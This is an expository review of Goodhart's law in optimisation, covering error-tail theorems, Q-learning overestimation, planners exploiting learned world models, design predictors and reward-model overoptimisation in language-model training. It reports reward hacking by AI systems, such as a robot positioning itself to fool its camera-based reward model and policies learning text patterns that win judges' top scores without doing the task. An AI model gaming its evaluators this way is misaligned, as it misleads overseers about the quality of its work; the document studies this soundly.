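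The theorem also doesn't show that training will find one of these policies. Both the reward and the KL divergence may grow instead, which leaves room for V to rise. Kwa and colleagues think a poor result is more likely when developers adjust β to hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. The policy can then raise its average score by making its rare errors more extreme, and stay at the target by lowering the quality of its ordinary outputs somewhat.

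Researchers demonstrated the basic pattern by training a small language model on a proxy with an artificial error. The proxy was V, the score from a reward model, plus a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The training held the KL divergence near 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with too many uses of "the". Later its outputs consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The result shows that ordinary training can find heavy-tailed errors, but it doesn't show that real reward models contain them, because the researchers added this one deliberately.

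### The tails of two reward models in 2024

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. They then used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. Pythia's scores for random sequences and Starling's scores for Llama's texts were both roughly normal. Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

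Random samples contain few extreme cases, so the team also used a gradient-based search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary texts. Llama was so unlikely to write it that a policy using it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 and raise the average score by only 0.02. These results showed nothing like the enormous rewards at low KL divergence that the theorem requires.

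The measurements are of U, so they support a light-tailed X only if we assume that heavy tails in V and X don't cancel out. The search also covered very few of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The two models are small by later standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

If errors are independent and light-tailed, V should keep rising, but an OpenAI team led by Leo Gao had already found that optimising a reward model hard enough eventually lowers the true score. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation for this discrepancy is that error and value are not independent. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones did not.

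### Errors that depend on the value

It is not enough for errors to be unbiased and light-tailed at every level of V, as a counterexample from the discussion of the 2023 post shows. In it, V is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise.

A plan with V above 1 can reach a threshold of 10 only if V itself is at least 10, which almost never happens. A plan with V near 1 needs an error of about 9, or 4.5 standard deviations, which is far more common. Nearly all the plans that pass therefore come from the noisy range, where a higher V still makes a plan more likely to pass. The average V of passing plans is about 0.57 at a threshold of 10 and 0.77 at 20, and it approaches 1 as the threshold rises. The original comment and a footnote in the 2024 paper both give the limit as 0, but that would require plans throughout the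 range to be equally likely to pass.

If the error had a variance of 4 everywhere, the average V would be about 2 at a threshold of 10 and 4 at 20. Removing the errors from the best plans has therefore made the outcome worse. When the error is independent of V, excellent plans reach the top of the ranking partly because the proxy overrates them as often as it overrates ordinary ones, and they lose that advantage when the proxy scores them accurately.

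The example produces actual harm if we change it slightly so that errors occur only where V lies between −3 and −1. At low thresholds, the plans that pass are mostly good ones with accurate scores, and their average V rises. At high thresholds, nearly all are bad plans with large errors, and their average V falls towards −1, well below the average of 0 for all plans. The care home's network would be in this position if it scored ordinary evenings accurately but strange ones unreliably, and most of the strange ones were bad.

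El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the average V of the plans that pass can go to minus infinity as the threshold rises. In their worst case, V is never positive, and the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of V. Only the tail of the error varies, and it is thicker where V is lower. Measuring the mean and variance of the error at each level of V would therefore not reveal the problem.

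El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system shows. The proxy underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn settings of the system, the correlation between proxy score and true value was 0.8. The best setting had a true value of 56,539, but the setting with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true value of only 986. They don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence, but it shows how the value and the error can become dependent without anyone building that in, since the same drift affects both.

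Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse two kinds of dependence. Here X is the error U − V, as in their results, although their paper defines the error as V − U when it sets out the model. In the first case, V and X are jointly normal and V has the larger variance. The average V then rises in proportion to the threshold t, and the covariance between V and X affects only the rate. If V has variance 2 and X has variance 1, the average V is about 0.67t with covariance 0, 0.6t with covariance 1, and t with covariance −1.

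In the other case, V follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and the error tends to be larger when V is smaller. Over all plans the error follows a power law, and the average V of plans with an error above x is 1/x^(b−1), where a higher b means a lighter tail. Selecting for high U therefore drives V toward zero, its minimum. V falls faster when the tail is lighter, because an error of a given size then requires a smaller V. At an error of 10, the average V is 0.01 if b is 3 and 0.001 if b is 4. At both values of b, the error is light-tailed for any fixed V above zero, and the overall tail is heavy only because V can be arbitrarily close to zero. The two cases show that a lighter tail isn't always safer, though they don't amount to a general theory of dependence.

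### Whether independence is a reasonable assumption

In a comment on the 2023 post, Leo Gao said he thought catastrophic Goodhart was much more likely to come from noise that depends on the thing people care about than from independent heavy-tailed noise. Another reviewer said that people usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy behaves differently in different domains. Examples include smiles and an expert who judges ordinary research proposals well but is helpless against one that contains superhuman manipulation. The reviewer did not expect such errors to behave at all like independent noise.

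Thomas and Kwa listed the independence of V and X among the post's strong assumptions. They expected complicated plans to have larger effects on the world and to be harder to evaluate, which would make V and X vary together. In the discussion, they defended independence as a reasonable starting point, arguing that some properties raise a plan's rating because they make it better, while others, such as sophisticated words or an optimistic tone, raise the rating without affecting the plan much. They chose to study the regressional kind of Goodhart's law because they wanted to show that optimisation can fail even when error and value are unrelated. One of them added that the extremal kind, in which the old relation breaks down in unfamiliar states, is "overall more important".

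For a network that reads high-level features, the critics seem to have the stronger case. The network's errors depend on how far a state is from the training distribution, and so does the true value V if most large changes to a good state make it worse. The tail theorems still show that independent errors are enough to keep optimisation from raising V above its average, though not to push V below it. Predicting harm requires knowing the true value of the states with the largest errors.

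Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know in advance whether the error X has a thicker tail than the true value V. They reason that V has no mathematical definition, so the tail of X can't be determined either, and nobody can predict the point at which further optimisation does harm. They call the strong form of Goodhart's law a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI and conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. Not knowing the tails is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the error's tail is thicker. To support that claim, they argue separately that errors can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves unconstrained. This is plausible for a neural network, but the theorems don't establish it.

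If the network's score U is capped at 100, the error X = U − V can be very large only where the true value V is very low. As El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out, the upper tail of the error is then essentially the lower tail of the true value. The damage still depends on how bad the worst states are and on whether any of them can score close to 100.

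## From network inputs to states an agent can reach

An experimenter searching for a fooling image can set every pixel, but the program in the care home can change the score only by acting on the home, for example by turning up the heating or moving a chair. Whether the program can reach an overrated input depends on the steps between its actions and the score.

### The chain from action to score

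1. The program takes an action a, and the state changes from s to s′.
2. Cameras and other sensors turn s′ into an observation, which leaves out most of the state.
3. A network called an encoder turns the observation into an internal representation z′, a list of numbers.
4. The value network reads z′ and outputs the score U(z′).

The program can't try out every plan on the residents, so it uses a world model, a network trained on past events to predict the result of an action. Many world models predict the next representation directly from the current one and the action, without working out the state or the observation. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that plan this way, choosing the actions whose predicted final representation is closest to the representation of a picture of the goal.

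If ẑ is the predicted representation, the error in a plan's score has two parts:

U(ẑ) − V(s′) = [U(ẑ) − U(z′)] + [U(z′) − V(s′)].

The first bracket is the error from the world model. It shows up as soon as the program carries out the plan, because the actual score U(z′) differs from the predicted one. The second bracket contains the errors of the sensors, the encoder and the value network, and it stays hidden until somebody checks on the residents. If the camera can't distinguish a sleeping resident from an unconscious one, both get the same score, however good the value network is. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but placed itself between the camera and the object in a way that tricked its reward model.

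### When limited control protects the agent

Limited control protects against Goodhart's curse if none of the states the agent can reach is badly overrated. The linear model of a network's score gives a rough idea of how much limited control can help. In that model, the score rises fastest in one direction in the space of pixel values. Suppose the agent has only k controls, and each shifts all d pixel values in its own random pattern. The change that raises the score fastest using those controls typically has a cosine of about √(k/d) with the fastest direction overall. With 20 controls and 150,528 pixel values, the cosine is about 0.01, so a change of a given size raises the score only about 1 per cent as much as it would if the agent could set each pixel.

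Real controls restrict an agent less, because their effects aren't random patterns and needn't be small. A lamp brightens the whole picture, and a network may well respond to that. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed that an attacker needs little control. They put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier read it as a speed-limit sign from various distances and angles. They couldn't change the pixels directly, so they searched for a sticker pattern that worked across many views.

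Planning with a learned world model removes much of the protection, because the planned actions are inputs to the world model and the agent can set them freely. A robot that moves in two dimensions and plans 25 steps ahead chooses 50 numbers. The robot may be unable to produce a strange camera image in the real world, but it can find a sequence of actions for which the model wrongly predicts a good image.

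### Maximising over noisy value estimates

Many agents learn the long-run value of each action instead of scoring predicted states. In Q-learning, Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. A discount γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. After each action, the agent observes the reward r and the new state s′, and moves Q(s, a) towards the target

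r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′.

Taking the maximum favors actions whose values are overestimated. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of this effect when all m actions in s′ are equally good and their errors are independent and uniform on [−ε, ε]. The highest of the m errors averages ε(m − 1)/(m + 1), so the target is too high by γε(m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. With errors between −1 and 1, five actions and a discount of 0.9, the average overestimate is 0.9 × 4/6 = 0.6.

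The agent then uses the inflated estimate to calculate the target for the previous state, where taking another maximum inflates it further. If every state has five equally good actions and each update brings fresh errors of the same size, the bias b settles where b = 0.9(b + 4/6), which gives b = 6, even though no single error is larger than 1. With a discount of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the bias settles at 66.

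Thrun and Schwartz point out that the overestimate varies, whereas an equal overestimate everywhere would do no harm. It is largest where many actions are about equally good, as in navigation, and close to zero where one action is clearly best, as is often true in games. Far from the goal, discounting leaves only small differences in true value, so a small bias can reverse the order. For a task with five actions per step and a reward of 1 at the end of 60 steps, they expect learning to fail unless ε is below 0.0094. In their simulated robot experiments, one type of network often learned values too high by 10 or more, although the reward for reaching the goal was 1.

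The errors don't have to be independent or come from random noise. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) prove that if m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values cancel out, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the average squared error. They also fitted curves to exact, noiseless values at a few sampled states. A more flexible curve that passed through every sample was less accurate between the samples and produced higher overestimates. They then trained DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, on Atari games and compared its estimates with the rewards it went on to collect. The estimates were consistently too high in the six games they plotted. In two games where the overestimates were extreme, the agent's score dropped when the overestimation began.

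Double Q-learning separates choosing an action from evaluating it. The agent learns two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, from different experiences. To update Q₁, it finds the action with the highest Q₁ value in the next state, s′, and uses Q₂'s value for that action in the target. If the errors of Q₂ are independent of those of Q₁, this removes the upward bias. Van Hasselt showed in *Double Q-learning* that the estimate can instead be too low, because the action with the highest Q₁ value may not be the best one.

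In Double DQN, the version for deep networks, Q₂ is an older copy of the same network. Double DQN gave more accurate estimates and better play on several Atari games. But a network and its recent copy share many errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the method as only a partial remedy.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that keeps acting while it learns has some protection against overestimates. If it overrates an action, it tends to try that action, gets less reward than it expected and lowers the estimate. An agent that learns only from recorded data can't correct its overestimates this way.

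Suppose the nurses' records contain no evening on which staff skipped the medicine round. The network still outputs a value for skipping it, based on patterns it learned from other evenings. If that value is too high, the maximum selects it, which raises the target for the previous step. The program then overrates everything that leads to an evening on which it could skip the round. More training on the same records can spread the mistake to earlier steps, and the records contain no outcome that would correct it. *SMAC* (2026) explains that the inflated targets can also reinforce the agent's preference for the bad action.

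Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), became a standard response. During training, it adds a penalty that lowers the values of a broad range of actions, while the recorded rewards counteract the penalty for actions in the data. This is meant to keep the estimate below the true value. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, notes that the estimates tend to be much too low, so a program trained this way may avoid a good evening because nobody has recorded one like it.

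### Planners that exploit a learned world model

Agrawal and colleagues compared two ways of planning with the same world model in a simulated maze. Gradient planning follows the gradient of the predicted distance to the goal. The cross-entropy method (CEM) samples many action sequences, keeps the best, samples new ones similar to those, and repeats. Gradient planning steadily reduced the predicted distance, but the robot's real distance from the goal hardly improved. With CEM, the predicted and real distances almost matched. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that following a gradient leads more easily to representations unlike any in the training data.

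But CEM is not safe in general. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran it on several published world models and carried out its current plan in a simulator after every round of the search. In a task where an agent has to get through a door in a wall, the plan reached the goal in 56 per cent of problems after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. The world model's predicted distance from the goal kept falling up to the usual limit of 30 rounds.

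The next table gives some of their results for 30-round searches. It shows how many problems the planner solved after at least one round, and how many of those the final plan failed to solve. MPPI is another planner that works by sampling.

| Task | Planner and world model | Share lost | Failed by final plan, out of those solved in some round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
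| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Robot arm and cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Two rooms | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| Maze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

The last row agrees with the result of Agrawal and colleagues, who used the same world model and a similar maze task. The shares somewhat exaggerate the damage, because an early plan may have succeeded by luck. But the fall from 56 to 39 per cent in the wall task is real. Stopping the search early still gave 56 per cent when Tian and colleagues used separate problems to choose the stopping point.

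They also compared 50 candidate plans from the same round of the wall task to measure how the search shifts from real differences between plans to errors. After 10 rounds, on average 85 per cent of the difference in predicted cost between two plans also appeared in their true costs. After 20 rounds, 44 per cent did, so the planner was choosing mostly on the model's errors.

In the wall task, the errors came from the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the video frames but only one in the stored positions, so the model underestimated how far an action would move it. The planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. The model's ordinary validation error still looked normal. After the researchers retrained the model on corrected positions, the final plan succeeded in 82 per cent of problems.

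Keeping each action within its usual range was not enough, because the planner still combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. In the cube task, only 3 per cent of actions fell outside the range of the training data, and forcing them back into it left the share of lost problems at 16 per cent. For most failing plans, the predicted final state looked as realistic as a real one, and the predicted cost was almost useless for telling failing plans from successful ones.

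Tian and colleagues got better results by training a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states, then penalising plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones. This raised success in the wall task from 39 to 76 per cent. Replanning can also help, since the agent sees where its first actions have led before it chooses the next. In the cube task, it raised the success of ordinary CEM from 64 to 70 per cent. Replanning corrects only the world model's part of the error, though, so an agent with a misleading camera would replan towards the same mistake.

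World models have misled real robots too. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot training in a world model to pick up a box learned to raise its hand into a lifting pose, at which point the simulated box jumped into its grasp. The researchers ran this behaviour on the real robot and used recordings of the result to correct the model. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that some robot policies learned actions that earned high reward in the model but made little sense in reality. Even so, these policies often worked well on the real robot.

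### Designs optimised against a predictor

In design work, the search often controls the network's input directly. A protein is a sequence of amino acids, and a program can generate any sequence and use a network to predict how well the protein will work. Laboratory tests are slow and expensive, so the search may evaluate thousands of candidates before anyone makes one.

Distance from the training data is one source of failure. In *Neural networks to learn protein sequence–function relationships from deep mutational scanning data*, researchers trained networks on slightly altered versions of a small bacterial protein, then used the networks to design five new versions, each further from the training data than the last. Only the one nearest the training data was soluble.

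AlphaFold, a network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, also outputs a confidence score that designers can maximise. *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution* used AlphaFold 2 to evolve proteins built from repeated units. One type, the β-solenoids, got high confidence scores but failed in the laboratory. The search often settled on these designs in as few as five generations, much faster than for the other types. This speed, which had seemed promising, may have been a sign that the search had found an error in the network. AlphaFold 2 is known to give confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures for repetitive sequences. *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures* did not find this fault in AlphaFold 3.

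AlphaFold 3 has a different weakness. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) reports that, in tests on 200 proteins, the model's predicted structures stayed the same with up to 40 per cent of the amino acids changed, even when the changes were chosen to destabilise the protein. A designer relying on these predictions could therefore make a protein less stable without seeing any difference in its predicted structure.

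Drug design has similar problems. One common score estimates how well a molecule fits its target protein. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* describes how a program can raise this score by adding long, flexible chains that touch more of the protein, but these chains make the molecule harder to produce and less able to cross cell membranes. In *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) searched for cancer drugs using three predictors. An unrestricted search improved the predicted properties but produced molecules far from the training data and unlike known drugs of that kind. When they required a minimum similarity to each predictor's training data, the designs shared a typical structure with known drugs, and one was an already approved drug. This shows that the unrestricted search left the region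 where the predictors were reliable, though a failed laboratory test would be stronger evidence.

An early remedy was to train the predictor not to overestimate the unfamiliar designs that gradient ascent would otherwise favour. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) did this using much the same idea as conservative Q-learning.

### Why a small average error is not enough

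Designers usually judge a predictor by its average accuracy on test data. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that a predictor that is wrong about only one candidate can explain almost all the variation in quality and still give its highest score to the worst candidate. If one candidate in 10,000 is badly overrated, a test on 100 random candidates will miss the problem 99 per cent of the time. A search through 50,000 candidates will almost certainly include at least one overrated candidate, and may choose it.

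Ma and Zhao fitted 432 predictors for tasks where they knew the true quality of every candidate. In the worst case, the rank correlation between a predictor's accuracy and the quality of its choices was 0.33. Letting the predictor choose from a pool and then checking its choice was a much better test, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 when they measured it thoroughly.

Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved a related result for agents that learn a reward function and then optimise their behaviour for it. For a given distribution of training data, a low enough average error in the learned reward guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed average error above zero, there are realistic distributions for which a policy can be optimal for the learned reward and still be bad.

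For example, suppose one kind of evening at the care home makes up 1 in 10,000 of the records, and the network overrates it by 100 points. This adds only 0.01 points to the average error, but if a program arranges such an evening every night, the network's score is 100 points too high every night. To be sure that the error on such evenings is at most 5 points, the engineers would need an average error below 0.0005 points. If such evenings were ten times rarer, the average error would have to be ten times smaller. No average error on the records is low enough to rule out a mistake about a kind of evening they don't contain.

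### Proxies that no policy can game

Skalse and colleagues ask for a stronger guarantee, which would hold however the agent searches. They call a proxy hackable if one policy (a rule for choosing actions) can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true value. With an unhackable proxy, moving to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the true value.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans each room or doesn't. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

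The first proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, one day in ten, averages 0.1 on both the proxy and the true value, while one that cleans only the kitchen, every day, averages 0 on the proxy and 1 in true value. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever an agent can vary its probabilities freely, even over a small range, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true value does, or if one of the two rates every policy the same.

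A policy's total reward is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by how often the policy visits that state and takes that action. If the proxy and the true value order policies differently, some small change in those frequencies raises the total under one and lowers it under the other. This is still true among policies close to the best, because small changes are possible there too.

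For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies nearly always exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on a single line.

Hackability is a much weaker condition than harm. In Neth's example, where V = x + 2y, x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is U = y, maximising the proxy also maximises the true value. The proxy is still hackable, because it ranks y = 1 with x = 0 (V = 2) above y = 0 with x = 5 (V = 5). Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, since a search for high scores is unlikely to come across most such pairs. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan use a narrower definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if the proxy correlates with the true value under some existing policy and optimising it leads to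 less true value than that policy had. This corresponds to the third claim about proxies, that maximising U lowers V.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the impossibility result to world models, even when the agent's reward is exactly right. It also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before a serious reversal becomes possible. Let δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the model's probability for an outcome and the true probability. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ). A reversal counts as serious if one policy's total reward is more than 1 higher than another's in the model but more than 1 lower in reality. With δ = 0.01, serious reversals are impossible up to a horizon of 11 steps, and with δ = 0.0001, up to 101 steps. Planning about ten times as far therefore requires a model 100 times as accurate.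 Tests on recorded data can't establish that accuracy, because δ depends on the worst prediction anywhere, including for actions that nobody has tried.

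## What happens when learned reward models are optimised

A language model writes its reward model's input directly, whereas a robot can change its proxy's input only by acting on the world. The state s is a question and a response, and U(s) is the score the reward model gives them. Developers train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses. The true value V depends on high-level features, such as whether the response is helpful, correct and honest. These features depend on the whole text, so one wrong dose can make a page of good medical advice harmful.

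The next step is to search for text with a high U, either by picking the best of n responses or by training the policy with RLHF. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token response can be any of 10²⁵⁰⁰ texts, nearly all of them unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

### The founding experiment

Tracking V throughout a search takes many human judgements, which are expensive to collect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a "gold" reward model in place of V, a network with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on human judgements. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against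 each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

They measured optimisation pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. They set the scores so that the starting policy averages 0 and gold scores have a standard deviation of 1. The gold score then followed these curves:

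- Best-of-n: V = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: V = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. In best-of-n, α is the initial gain in gold score per unit of d, and β determines how quickly further gains shrink and turn into losses. In reinforcement learning, α is the gold score at d = 1, and β sets the rate of decline. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

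The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the peak is α²/(4β), at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, it is βd, at d = e^(α/β − 1). The next table shows best-of-n with invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.2, and a proxy score that rises by 1.3 for each unit of d.

| Number of responses n | d | Proxy score | Gold score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.54 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
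| 100 | 1.90 | 2.47 | 1.18 | 1.29 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 3.16 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 4.11 | 1.16 | 2.95 |
| 1 billion | 4.44 | 5.77 | 0.50 | 5.28 |

The gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 responses. The proxy overestimates the gold score from the beginning, but harder selection lowers the gold score only after the peak. It would take about 200 billion responses to bring the gold score back to 0.

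Gao and colleagues divide the overestimate into two parts. They attribute the first, which comes from the difference of 0.3 between the proxy's slope and α, to regressional Goodhart. They attribute most of the second, the β term, to extremal Goodhart, as the search moves to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. At n = 1,000, the first part is 0.73 and the second is 1.18. The unfamiliar responses could plausibly have made the gold score fall, which independent normal errors could not have done.

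Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores started to fall later. More data also helped, although reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it started from better responses, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, and didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence.

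Reinforcement learning reached the same proxy score as best-of-n at a much larger KL divergence from the starting policy. Best-of-n only samples from the starting policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last. We therefore can't use KL divergence to compare how hard different methods have optimised.

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. A rise followed by a fall is one of four courses that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes for the true reward as selection gets stricter. The true reward can also rise throughout, fall throughout,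 or fall and then rise.

### Larger reward models and more data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new questions. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. This held even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels.

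Their explanation uses the same mathematics as the optimizer's curse. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and, in their simplified model, give no information about any others. If true values are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the gain from choosing the best of those responses is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2M)). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit from 3.8σ to only 5.2σ. The limit explains why further selection stops helping, but further selection does harm only if the reward model also scores the responses found by a larger search inaccurately. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes best-of-n as having two phases, with the reward model a good guide until n is large enough to produce atypical responses that it scores inaccurately.

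Many newer reward models are language models that compare two responses and pick the better one, and some write out their reasoning first. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained such judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, then used the trained judges to train policies to write stories. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and training made that one more likely relative to the other. The gold judge compared stories from different stages of training, and its choices determined each stage's Elo rating, as in chess. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of comparisons.

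Larger judges produced better policies. When verdict-only judges were used to train a 4-billion-parameter policy, its peak rating was 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. But policies still declined after their peak, losing an average of 60 points by the end of training with verdict-only judges and 130 with judges that reasoned. In one run with a reasoning judge, the rating fell from 803 to 501, which means the gold judge would prefer the peak version about 85 per cent of the time.

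The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs at every size, yet they produced the lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. One judge trained a better policy when it had been trained for 250 steps and was 79.2 per cent accurate than when it had been trained for 300 steps and was 82.3 per cent accurate. As with design predictors, accuracy on ordinary data poorly predicted the results of the search.

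Larger policies peaked earlier under a reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320, while smaller ones were still near their peak when the runs ended at around step 460. This needn't conflict with the earlier finding that policy size hardly matters, since Gao and colleagues measured distance by KL divergence, and a larger policy may move further with each step. Another set of runs had been held back by too little optimisation, and loosening the constraint that kept the policy close to its starting point raised the gold rating from 357 to 1,122.

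### When the gold model is also wrong

All these experiments measure how far one network's scores depart from another's. If the gold model scores flattery too highly, the experiment treats flattery as truly valuable, and if the proxy has learned the same error, the experiment shows no overestimate. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models.

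*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the gold model failed. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and its scores were used to train judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. When policies were trained with judges that didn't reason, the training score rose and the gold score fell, which is the familiar pattern, even when the judge had 14 billion parameters. Policies trained with reasoning judges, some with only 4 billion parameters, got very high gold scores, even on new questions.

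When the researchers read the responses, they found that these policies had learned a pattern of text that earned the study's highest scores from the gold judge without doing what the user had asked. The pattern also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where a policy with 8 billion parameters beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 per cent of creative-writing comparisons and ranked above much stronger models. This happened even though the researchers had given the judges instructions meant to prevent such outputs.

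Liu and colleagues found that reasoning judges did better by the gold judge's score, whereas Raychev and colleagues usually found that they did worse. In the first study, the reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's own reasoning, and they lost their advantage without that training. In the second, the gold judge gave only verdicts, as did the judges that did best. In both studies, the more successful judges resembled the gold judge more closely, so part of their success may come from sharing its errors. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results. When they asked a different judge to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the model trained with a verdict-only judge in 42 pairs, too few to show a difference. In one of their highly rated runs, 94 per cent of the stories began with the same line.

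An experiment with an exact measure of V avoids this problem. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a policy on the scores of deliberately flawed verifiers while an exact program scored every response. Training on the exact score raised the true score on new test items from 0.73 to an average of 0.87. One flawed verifier underrated the responses, with average scores of 0.62 and 0.46 in two runs, but the true score still rose to 0.88 and 0.84. Another flaw gave the policy no learning signal in 137 of 150 steps, and its true score drifted to 0.71. The paper concludes that training exploits a verifier when it overrates behaviour that the policy can reach. A large error does little damage if it lowers the score or concerns text that the policy never writes.

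### Surface features and unnatural text

Some responses that reward models overrate look normal. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models often favour longer responses, lists over prose, technical jargon and agreement with the user, even when these add nothing. This bias comes partly from the training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer responses are over-represented among those that annotators choose. Length is a fair sign of quality in ordinary responses, but a policy can add length without adding quality. A gold model trained on similar choices may have the same bias, so comparing it with the proxy may not reveal the error.

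Newer reward models have reduced some of these biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where each gave the correct answer its highest score. It then changed the questions to include an answer suggested by the user. All five models shifted towards agreeing with the user, though the four newer ones shifted much less than the older one. Because tests of this kind compare scores on responses supplied by the experimenter, they can show overestimation, but not whether training against the reward model would lower quality.

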